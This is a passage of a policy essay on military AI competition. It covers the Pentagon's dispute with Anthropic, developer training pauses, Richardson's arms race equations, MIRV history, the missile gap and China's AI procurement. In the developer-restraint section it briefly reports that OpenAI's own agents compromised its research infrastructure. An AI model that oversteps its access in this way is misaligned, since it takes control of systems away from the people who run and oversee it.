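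The Pentagon has so far won the right to exclude Claude, but it has not obtained Claude on its own terms. It can buy models from other companies, so how much Anthropic's refusal hurts it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If competitors' models are nearly as good, the Pentagon loses little, but in that case no single developer has a decisive lead. If one developer did have such a lead, its refusal would be a serious military problem, and the government would have a much stronger reason to compel it to cooperate. Anthropic already argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

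### Restraint by developers

Anthropic's refusal limited how the military could use a finished model. Developers can also slow the training of new ones. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. OpenAI did pause some training in July 2026, after its own agents compromised its research infrastructure.

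Unlike a delay at a military program office, a pause by a developer slows the part of the competition that Aschenbrenner thinks will be decisive. But it also shrinks the developer's lead. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival loses half that lead if it stops for two months while the rival keeps going. Its managers may therefore end the pause before they have solved the problem that prompted it.

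To make restraint less of a disadvantage for any one company, Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, independent audits, and penalties for developers or countries that break the rules, such as losing access to advanced chips. He thinks audits are feasible for frontier models because they depend on huge, visible data centers. Until something like this exists, restraint depends on how large each developer judges the danger to be and how close it thinks its rivals are.

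### How a model lead could become military power

Cyber operations would be the clearest test of the decisive-lead argument, because a small unit can carry them out. In an exercise, the attackers could have the newest model and the defenders one that is six months older. If a team of fifty repeatedly disabled well-protected military networks, and the defenders couldn't repair them in time, that would be strong evidence that a short lead can produce military power without broad adoption. If the defenders could use the older model to find and fix most of the same flaws, a rival six months behind would have little to fear. The attack might also succeed but give ordinary units only a few days to exploit the confusion, in which case its value would depend on the quality of those units.

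For nuclear weapons, the best evidence would be what governments do with their own forces. A state that believed a rival could suddenly find its submarines would probably move them, build more or hide weapons elsewhere. Such changes would show that the state feared a decisive lead, though that fear could be mistaken.

How quickly a government can get the best model also matters. Mitre advised the government to look for paths to a wonder weapon by giving operators AI on suitable networks, with enough compute to experiment. That requires an agreement with the developer, security approval and people who know what to look for. If a developer is six months ahead and these steps take nine months, rivals will have matched the model before the developer's own government can use it. The dispute over Claude had already lasted longer than that by November 2026.

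## Whether rivals' actions or domestic interests drive an arms race

The arguments so far mostly assume that a state arms in response to what its rival has or may soon have, which scholars call the action-reaction dynamic. If this dynamic drives military AI competition, slow adoption on one side could calm the other. A competing explanation is bureaucratic momentum, in which military services, laboratories, firms and legislators at home keep a build-up going whatever the rival does. In that case, the Pentagon would keep buying even if China made no further advances, and friction would matter mainly by determining which programs start and which never end.

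### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, devised the best-known model of action and reaction. Let x and y be the arms levels of two states. The levels change at these rates:

x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first state's response to its rival's arms. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as measures of mutual fear. The term −ax represents how much the expense and fatigue of a state's own arms slow its further arming. The constant g is a standing grievance against the rival, or goodwill if it is negative. The second equation describes the rival in the same way. Arms levels settle when ab, the product of the two states' restraint coefficients, exceeds kl, the product of their response coefficients.

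In an invented example with time measured in years, a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10. Each side stops arming when 0.5x − x + 10 is zero, so both settle at 20. If friction halves the speed at which both sides adjust, every term on the right-hand side is halved and they still settle at 20. Starting from nothing, they take about 2.8 years to get halfway there instead of 1.4.

If the response is stronger, with k and l at 0.8, both sides settle at 50. At 1.2, arms grow without limit and in the long run double about every 3.5 years. Halving the speed of adjustment lengthens the doubling time to about 7 years, but arms still grow without limit.

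Friction therefore changes the level at which an arms race settles only if it weakens a state's response to its rival. If it just delays the response, it changes the timing. A service would lower k, for example, if it refused to give up money for a new weapon however alarming the rival's version was. One side's refusal can be enough to restrain both. If k falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while l stays at 0.8, the first state settles at about 21 and its rival at about 26, instead of 50 each. The first state ends up behind, however, and its generals may find that more worrying than the smaller total is reassuring.

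Nobody has measured these coefficients for the United States and China, and it isn't clear what x should stand for. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this vagueness both a strength and a weakness, because the model fits many situations but nobody can test it without adding an interpretation. The choice of x matters a great deal for military AI. Delays between buying a system and fielding it in an American brigade slow China's response if Chinese planners react to what American units can do, but hardly affect it if they react to budgets and announcements.

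### Interests at home

In the 1970s the political scientists Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued that treating each government as a single actor responding to its rival leaves out most of how weapons come about. Military services, laboratories, contractors, budget officials and legislators, all with different aims, bargain over a weapon for years. James Kurth, another political scientist, noticed that a large aerospace company tended to get a new contract at about the time its old one ran out, often for a similar product. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed, for example, built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident.

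The services also compete with each other. CSET, the Georgetown center where Probasco works, describes a 1948 meeting in Key West at which the first secretary of defense asked the service chiefs, "Who will do what with what?" The Air Force and the Navy both wanted the strategic nuclear mission. The resulting agreement divided the main functions among the services, but the services kept quarreling over atomic weapons and missiles.

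The same interests can delay one weapon and protect another. Leitenberg, in *The Origin of MIRV*, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who had promoted the air-launched cruise missile since the mid-1960s. Garwin said the Air Force kept canceling it because it threatened the B-1 bomber. A bomber that can fire from a distance has less need to fly through enemy defenses, so the missile weakened the case for an expensive new aircraft. President Carter chose the missile and canceled the B-1, but President Reagan revived the bomber. Garwin was an advocate for the missile, so his account of the Air Force's motives is one-sided, but what he describes resembles the resistance to drones that Steckler found among Army aviators.

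Friction and momentum are therefore often the same behavior at different stages of a program. An AI system that threatens crewed squadrons meets resistance at first, which gives a rival time. If the system survives long enough to acquire a budget line, a contractor, a training school and officers who were promoted because of it, those people will resist its removal, and it can stay in service long after the reason for it has gone. Maven already has a vendor and units that rely on it. The data centers in the administration's $46 billion proposal would create construction jobs that legislators would want to keep.

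### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, questioned whether the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race. His *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) disputed the common view that American officials exaggerated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so forced Moscow to build more. He compared 51 official American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top in 42.

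Wohlstetter compared American and Soviet spending in the second part of the essay, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. In constant 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet spending rose steadily over the same period. New missiles had attracted attention while the Air Force retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers. He concluded that two states moving in such different directions were in a competition, "but hardly a race."

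Wohlstetter also denied that a bigger threat always brings a bigger response. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, decided against a large missile defense of American cities because he expected the Soviet missile force to grow enough to overwhelm it. A 1958 study had imagined an arms race in which the West might eventually need half a million missiles. At the going price, these would have cost more than the American national product, and Wohlstetter pointed out that any government would stop long before that. He thought theorists of the spiral had overlooked the restraining effect of cost, which Richardson's model included.

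He found the domestic account little more convincing. He accepted that bureaucratic interests mattered but saw no reason why the advocates of strategic spending should usually win, since other offices compete for the money and some exist to cut budgets. He wrote that bureaucratic theory suggested "sluggishness and resistance to change." The government had canceled a nuclear-powered aircraft after spending ten years on it.

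Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence against the claim that the American budget kept rising, but weaker evidence against action and reaction in general. With the first set of invented numbers, a state that starts with 40 units of arms will cut them while a rival that starts with none builds up, because both are moving toward 20. The United States had about ten times as many strategic bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, so American decline and Soviet growth could both have been responses to that gap. Wohlstetter wrote that if "reaction" can include spending less, the theory is only "a portentous tautology." He has a point, because a model that fits a rise and a fall equally well explains neither unless someone sets its coefficients in advance.

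A bigger problem is that his count of American warheads stops in 1972, shortly after the United States began putting several on each missile. That change could multiply the number of warheads without adding any missiles, and it would barely change budgets.

### MIRV

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile. A small maneuvering stage releases the warheads one after another toward separate targets. Proponents of both accounts of arms races cite MIRVs as an example.

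Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes how his grandfather, the former Pentagon official Paul C. Warnke, answered Wohlstetter in 1975. According to the elder Warnke, the Soviet Union moved toward missile defenses in the mid-1960s, the United States responded with its own defenses and with multiple warheads to get past the Soviet ones, and the Soviets then began to do the same. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill. The debate continued after the Cold War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which supports modernizing American nuclear forces, dismissed the idea that modernization would set off another arms spiral.

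The dates don't fit Warnke's account of how MIRV began. In 1961 and 1962, planners for the Minuteman II missile found they had more targets than missiles, and splitting each missile's payload would let them cover the targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate this in 1968. Asked whether MIRV was a response to Soviet missile defenses, he replied, "Not entirely." The technology was also becoming available. By 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, weapons laboratories had designed small hydrogen bombs, and engineers had space vehicles that could place several satellites in different orbits.

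In the summer of 1964 an Air Force contractor proposed launching several separately targeted warheads from a single missile. That autumn the Pentagon decided to develop this system, called MIRV, for the Air Force's Minuteman and told the Navy to include it in the design of its next submarine missile. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary in 1969, told senators that Congress had funded MIRV before Washington knew about Galosh, the missile defense around Moscow. He may have had a tactical reason to say so, because negotiations over missile defense were approaching and a weapon whose justification didn't depend on Galosh would be harder to bargain away. But Foster had told the Senate much the same under the previous administration.

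Senior civilians pushed for MIRV and had to persuade the Joint Chiefs, who at first preferred a single large warhead. McNamara wanted MIRV partly to help him resist his own military leaders, who were asking for a missile defense and many more missiles. Multiple warheads helped him argue that defenses would fail, and they covered more targets without more missiles. Leitenberg rejects the idea that MIRV began as a way to get past Soviet defenses, which he calls the most widespread notion about the program. McNamara cited those defenses to argue for a weapon that already had other supporters.

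Legislators took up MIRVs late. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on them in July and August 1969, and its report discussed the program's "point of no return." The United States deployed its first MIRVs the following year. In 1972 a treaty strictly limited missile defenses, which removed the best-known justification for MIRVs. Garwin recalled that the U.S. government "did not really consider giving them up." The government argued that Moscow would never accept a ban on something the Americans had tested and the Soviets hadn't.

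The Soviet Union put MIRVs on its land-based missiles in about 1975 and on its submarines in 1978. In *MIRV* (1976), a then-classified history from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, Daniel Buchonnet conceded that the American systems "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race" because Moscow could see them as preparation for a first strike. Some of the Soviet research must have begun before the American deployment, so even in this case the Soviets weren't simply copying the Americans.

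The MIRV case therefore supports the domestic account of why the United States built the weapon and kept it, and the action-reaction account of what happened next. The Soviet Union did matter to the American decision, because its growing forces supplied the list of targets. But no particular Soviet move started the program, and it continued even after Soviet defenses were limited. The roughly six years between the decision and the first deployment gave critics time to organize, but the delay affected only when MIRV was deployed.

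Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research chief, thought so many lines of technical work led to MIRV that nobody could have stopped it. Leitenberg disagrees, because the government made separate, visible decisions to develop and deploy it: "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons." The same objection applies to claims that armies will field autonomous weapons simply because engineers can build them.

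### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scharre (2021) wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "there is no AI arms race," though he still thought military competition in AI was dangerous. He rejected the label mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and because military spending on it was growing far more slowly than arms spending does in a real race. He thought the competition was closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

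Scharre's spending test is sensible, and Wohlstetter would have approved of it, but the result may not last. The administration's infrastructure proposal alone is more than four times what the Pentagon spends on AI in a year, if Scharre's later estimate that AI accounts for 1 percent of the budget is right. The proposal may not pass, the money would not all be spent in one year, and data centers aren't weapons. Still, a few such packages would make the growth in spending look much less ordinary. The defense budget also leaves out what private companies spend on frontier models, which a government could later turn to military use. Whether to count that as arms spending depends on how easily a government could convert the models.

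The choice between "arms race" and "security dilemma" matters less than it seems, because a security dilemma is already an action-reaction dynamic. Scharre can accept that each side responds to the other's arms (k and l are above zero in Richardson's model) and still believe that the restraints are strong enough to prevent a runaway race. He worries that belief in a race could weaken those restraints. CNAS (2019), the Washington think tank where he works, summarized his earlier warning that the perception of a race would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems. If he is right, a slow build-up could become a fast one even if neither army's capabilities changed.

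### Demonstrations in other countries' wars

Wars outside the great powers may give rivals something to react to long before their own armies have changed. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang treat such wars as laboratories for military AI. They argue that these wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons, which then feeds racing between great powers in ways that make war between them more likely.

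They consider the first step close to certain. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognize targets near the end of their flight. The war has cut development cycles from years to months. The results also spread to other countries. By one estimate, about four-fifths of the most important electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised up to 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory, and lessons from Iranian drones in Ukraine have improved weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

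Wartime demonstrations are a serious problem for the hope that friction keeps a race slow. An American general doesn't need to wait for a Chinese brigade to adopt a guidance module if he can watch a Russian one use it. But a demonstration only shows that a weapon works for the army using it. The Ukrainians and Russians had strong reasons to bypass their own procedures, and an army at peace that copies their drones will still have to write requirements, train crews and find radio frequencies.

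Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang are much less sure of the second step, that racing raises the risk of war. It could do so if leaders think AI favors the attacker, since each side would then be afraid to wait, or if automated systems leave too little time for decisions in a crisis. Research on earlier arms races also finds them most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China are. But cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armored attacks, and competition tends to be calmer when the defender has the advantage. Many armed forces may also be modernizing in parallel with little regard to each other. Kempkey and her colleagues conclude that the added risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest," which seems about right.

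They point out that armed forces elsewhere moved money into drones and counter-drone defenses after the war in Ukraine began. Militaries reacting to their rivals would produce this shift, but so would officers who already wanted drones and now had a war to cite in their budget requests, much as McNamara cited Soviet missile defenses. Spending figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

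### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Rising budgets are poor evidence either way, because both accounts can explain them. The details of a program are more useful.

| What to observe | If rivals' actions drive the build-up | If domestic interests drive it |
|---|---|---|
| When funding begins | After officials learn of a rival's program | Before that, or as an older contract runs out |
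| What the money buys | Answers to the rival's particular weapons | Systems close to what each service already operates |
| What happens when the rival cuts back or fails | Spending falls after a delay | Spending continues with a new justification |
| Armed forces with no serious rival | They buy much less | They buy similar systems if they have similar supporters |

The first test settled much of the argument about how MIRV began, but it requires dated records, and the Pentagon didn't release the Livermore history until 1997. American budget documents would allow a rough version of the test for AI today. Nothing comparable exists for China, so if a Chinese program had its own domestic supporters, an outsider could mistake it for a response to Washington.

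A rival's failure helps distinguish the two explanations better than its success does, because only the action-reaction account predicts that spending will fall after a failure. The Pentagon's Replicator drone program, announced in 2023, is one such case. If Chinese orders for counter-drone defenses rose after the announcement and fell once the American shortfall was public, Beijing was probably reacting to what the Pentagon could field. If orders stayed high, Beijing may have been reacting to the announcement itself, or China's military services and arms manufacturers may have used the announcement to justify orders that served their own interests.

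## Perceived capability gaps and threat inflation

If China ordered counter-drone defenses because of Replicator, it was preparing for drones that mostly never arrived. An arms race can continue for years if a government thinks its rival may soon have a weapon in large numbers and can't see the rival's delays. Threat inflation is a public or official estimate of a rival's capability that goes beyond the evidence. It can come from honest error or exaggeration, and the best-documented American case involved both.

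### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

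The agencies kept revising their figure for 1961. Starting in 1960, they counted launchers instead of missiles, because a missile without a launcher is not an immediate threat.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for 1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 |
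| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | – |

The actual number in mid-1961 was four, according to Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history.

American analysts could monitor Soviet test launches but knew very little about production. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, a CIA paper treated the claim as fact. That August, a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash program, but it still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

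By April 1960 a joint working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. One CIA branch chief calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the rest. The CIA's analysts also concluded that the lack of evidence didn't prove there were no missiles. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them.

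Several groups gained from the high estimates. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the most exaggerated ones came from the Air Force, which operated bombers and land-based missiles and was the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest estimates. Senators who opposed the Eisenhower administration, including Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, supported Air Force generals who criticized its defense policy. Khrushchev also gained some of the prestige of a large missile force without paying for one.

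These interests don't explain the whole error. The CIA had no stake in selling missiles, yet the estimate it endorsed in February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. Its analysts had reasonably assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they kept testing. But that missile was cumbersome, needed enormous support facilities and couldn't hold its fuel for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. The delay therefore came mostly from the technology and a deliberate choice rather than from organizational friction, but a bureaucratic delay would have been just as hard for Washington to detect.

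In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August, the first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, satellites found ICBM complexes still under construction.

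The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate that settled the question of Soviet missile strength for most of the agencies. The Air Force dissented, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a substantial missile force. By then the United States had been ahead for some time, probably since 1959, and had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

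All these historical accounts come from the CIA, which gained a larger role in military intelligence after the dispute and so had an interest in how people remembered it. But the declassified estimates support the main facts.

### Why AI invites the same mistake

In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told senators that roughly 20 percent of Soviet ICBM tests failed after launch. He didn't know how many missiles had failed before leaving the ground. Newspapers, meanwhile, reported American launch failures. Officials who compare military AI programs have a similar problem. An American official sees her own program's delays firsthand, but she learns about its Chinese equivalent from a request for bids, a parade or an article on doctrine.

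In a hypothetical example, the United States and China each start 100 military AI projects, and 20 on each side reach regular use within three years. Each government knows about its own 80 failures but sees few of its rival's, so it assumes that 60 of the rival's projects succeeded. Neither has lied, but both conclude they are behind by three to one. If both respond by starting more projects, each will have new reasons to worry.

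A perceived gap can also arise from estimating what a rival could do instead of what it will probably do. In 1959 the defense secretary testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, because analysts had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Warnings about AI often rely on estimates of what a rival could do. China could put a capable model in every headquarters, but so could the United States, and American experience suggests that the result would fall well short of what was possible.

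Software is also much harder to count than missiles. A Soviet ICBM complex had large launch pads and a rail spur, and it took about two years to build. A headquarters that relies on a language model looks the same from above as one that doesn't. Analysts can find data centers in satellite images, but they can learn little from a data center's size about which brigades use the models it runs.

Officials can also cite a rival's progress to overcome resistance at home. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) argue in *China's Military AI Wish List* that China's rapid prototyping "should further motivate" American leaders to reform defense procurement. The reform may well be worthwhile, and citing a competitor to support it is not dishonest. But the argument is more persuasive the faster China appears to be moving, so people frustrated by American delays have little reason to look for delays in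 China.

### What the People's Liberation Army has asked for, bought and shown

The best public evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from procurement documents. Probasco and her co-authors at CSET examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests covered tools for choosing targets, tracking American ships and submarines, and making deepfakes. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

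These requests show wide interest and a willingness to experiment, but the count is broad and includes virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. Most of the projects had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The seven years that the US Navy spent on the Fire Scout helicopter isn't a fair comparison, because American offices also buy small prototypes quickly and the long delays come later. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual requests.

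Newer documents show PLA units asking for commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a system based on a DeepSeek model that could translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, enough for research but far too few to equip an army. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption, yet they conclude that there is "little doubt" the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI. The requests are good evidence of development but weak evidence of deployment. Their article argues for tighter limits on chip exports and appeared shortly before a House committee was due to discuss them.

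Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still lead in this work and that newer firms play a substantial part despite continuing barriers. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, the study covered 2,857 award notices and 1,560 winning organizations, of which 338 won more than once. More than three-quarters of the winners appear only once. The PLA may be trying many suppliers, or its trials may seldom lead to further orders, which is a common complaint about the Pentagon.

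There is less public evidence of fielding. China's September 2025 military parade featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that China has built such vehicles, but not how well they work without human help or how many units can use them.

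Most evidence of the PLA's own complaints is indirect. Its interest in AI decision support suggests doubts about its officers, and Probasco and her colleagues write that China's big defense companies have struggled to develop the technology the PLA needs. Procurement requests also hint at dissatisfaction, since an army that asks for a better way to find submarines is probably unhappy with its current one. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, while others specify American chips, so Chinese units may face a conflict between official policy and the equipment they want. This looks like ordinary organizational friction, but nobody has described it from inside the PLA as Steckler did for the US Army.

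American claims of falling behind China in adopting AI are unproven. Horowitz and Steckler both worry about Chinese adoption, but neither has figures for how many Chinese units use AI regularly. On the public evidence, the United States is ahead in using AI in combat, because Maven has helped select thousands of targets in Iran and China has nothing comparable on record. But China hasn't recently fought a war in which outsiders could observe its use of AI, so this comparison is weak evidence of what Chinese units can do.

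### The danger of dismissing a real lead

American officials overestimated the Soviet ICBM force during the missile gap dispute, but the Soviets were able to build ICBMs. The number of launchers rose from four in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 the year after that. A later estimate in State Department records put the number at 205–235 in mid-1964. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, so Europeans had good reason to worry throughout the dispute. American officials later underestimated the Soviet force, and most of the forecasts that Wohlstetter collected were too low.

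A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was thorough. By September 1961, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If the Soviets had hidden ten complexes and analysts had an even, independent chance of spotting each one, the chance of missing all ten would have been about one in a thousand. With only two hidden complexes, the chance of missing both would have been one in four. Analysts could therefore rule out a large force but not a few extra sites, and the upper end of their range, 25 launchers, allowed for some they hadn't found.

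Outsiders are much less likely to spot a Chinese headquarters that uses AI every day than an American one. The chances of spotting each Chinese headquarters also aren't independent, because one secrecy rule can hide them all. The lack of public evidence of Chinese adoption is therefore only weak evidence that China is adopting AI slowly. China also plausibly leads in some areas. For example, Probasco and her colleagues describe it as a leader in facial recognition, which has obvious uses in military surveillance.

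A correct estimate of a rival's software also goes out of date faster than one of its missiles. In September 1961, analysts could predict that the Soviet missile force would grow little over the next few months because its new launch complexes were unfinished. Once commanders approve a software tool, they can send it to hundreds of units in a day. Those units would still need time to train with the tool and learn to trust it, but a rival could get much less warning than it would of a new missile force.

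### Kreps on prolonged ambiguity

Sarah Kreps argues for developing AGI quickly and openly because she sees the uncertain period before it arrives as dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she expects that period to last 15 to 30 years and compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She suggests that other governments could follow progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and evidence of how much compute developers use.

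The missile gap supports her claim that uncertainty makes rivals overreact, but it also shows that partial openness can mislead. Washington could observe Soviet missile tests fairly well but saw almost nothing of deployment, so the successful tests led it to overestimate the force. Published evaluations of AI models could have the same effect. Chinese officials would learn how capable an American model was without learning whether any brigade relied on it, and they might assume that deployment had kept pace with capability.

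Revealing the true capability gap can also frighten the weaker side. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, a year after American analysts had established how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Some historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory and could no longer bluff about the number. If so, the same accurate count that reassured the Americans made the Soviet Union's problem worse.

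Kreps admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She hopes for gradual, verifiable steps, because even rivals want to avoid a disastrous miscalculation. She also hopes rivals could use AGI to run simulations and compare how each would interpret a move in a crisis. But each side would have to trust the other's simulations, which would be difficult for secretive rivals.

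### Whether fear of AGI could cause a preventive strike

A preventive strike is an attack launched because fighting a rival now seems better than facing a stronger one later. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz explains why he doubts the three conditions under which China might launch such a strike to stop an American AGI project.

The first assumption is that AGI would arrive at a single moment. Horowitz thinks people could still be arguing about its arrival in fifteen years, because they tend to stop calling something AI once they know how to do it. The second is that reaching AGI later would be worthless. An attacker would need to be almost certain that it couldn't catch up and that its nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. The third is that the attacker could see American progress clearly enough to choose its targets and timing, but Horowitz doubts its intelligence would be that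 timely. He adds that states almost never start a major war out of a period of calm.

His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that sabotage and assassinations, like those in Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear program, were more likely. Horowitz replied that AI companies probably already face cyberattacks every day. He also noted how hard it had been to carry out Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

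These are good reasons to doubt that a strike would make sense, but leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same collection as Kreps, arguing that stability depends less on how fast AGI is approaching than on what leaders expect it to do.

A simple calculation shows how much those expectations matter. Suppose a leader rates the harm from a rival's AGI monopoly at 100 and the harm from a limited war at 20, and thinks a strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing the monopoly. A strike then seems worthwhile if he believes the monopoly is more than 40 percent likely. Better protection for the rival's data centers might cut the strike's chance of success to 25 percent, which would raise that threshold to 80 percent. If he expects the strike to start a nuclear war and rates that harm at 60, a strike would not seem worthwhile at either chance of success, even if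 he were certain of the monopoly.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection can undermine reassurance, because a state that hides and hardens its data centers may look more threatening. The disclosures Kreps favors could calm a rival, but they could also help it meet Horowitz's third condition by revealing when and where to strike.

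Mueller also notes that China may not want to attack. It might let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could and then try to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would give them some reason for that doubt.

Mueller expects that organizational friction will make armed forces take more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives. If Chinese leaders expect the same, they have less reason to strike, since they would have time to catch up. But the need to attract investment gives AI companies strong incentives to promise sudden, enormous changes. Mueller advises the American government to avoid overselling AGI's military potential, though he thinks it has little influence on these expectations compared with the companies.

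### Which disclosures would help

Slow adoption of military AI reassures a rival only if the rival can see that adoption is slow and believes it. For four years, the small size of the Soviet missile force reassured nobody in Washington. Friction that rivals cannot see prolongs the period in which each side has to guess at the other's capabilities.

American delays are much easier to see than Chinese ones, so they may reassure China more than Chinese delays reassure the United States. Even so, a Chinese analyst could reasonably suspect that an American general who complains of falling behind just wants a bigger budget, as the Air Force did in 1960.

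The most useful disclosures would concern what armed forces do with AI. Each government could say roughly how many units use AI to choose targets or plan operations, and which decisions it doesn't allow AI to make. Limits would be easier to get governments to disclose, because a government can announce them without revealing a weakness, while a state that is behind may prefer to bluff about how widely it uses AI. Probasco and her colleagues recommend American talks with China on the responsible use of decision-support systems, though they think binding commitments are unlikely. Each side would also need a way to check the other's statements.

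The United States could improve its estimates without waiting for China. A public assessment of Chinese military AI could separate what the PLA has requested, bought, delivered to units and used regularly. For each stage, it could give a range and explain how much of the PLA is visible to analysts, as the September 1961 estimate did for Soviet launch sites. Officials would then find it harder to present a request for sixteen chips as a fielded capability, or to treat a lack of evidence as proof that China is behind.

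## Whether generative AI in defense departments escaped the usual delays

The US Defense Department publishes much more about its use of AI than China's armed forces do, so its rollout of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) is the best test so far of the claim that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the number of department personnel who had used generative AI rose from about 80,000 to 1.7 million. This was much faster than anything in Steckler's account of American drones. But the rise began three years after ChatGPT's release, and the department's figures are better evidence of how many people opened the software than of what changed as a result.

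### From restrictions to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon began by studying generative AI and limiting its use. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to find safe and useful applications. A month later the Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using web-based AI tools for official work because it was worried about data security. Task Force Lima ended in December 2024.

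Military laboratories built their own chatbots in the meantime. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called these models "homebrew" and said about 80,000 people used generative AI when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael gives the same number for December 2025. If both are right, the number of users hardly grew in 2025. Michael blamed unclear rules and said staff didn't know where to find a tool.

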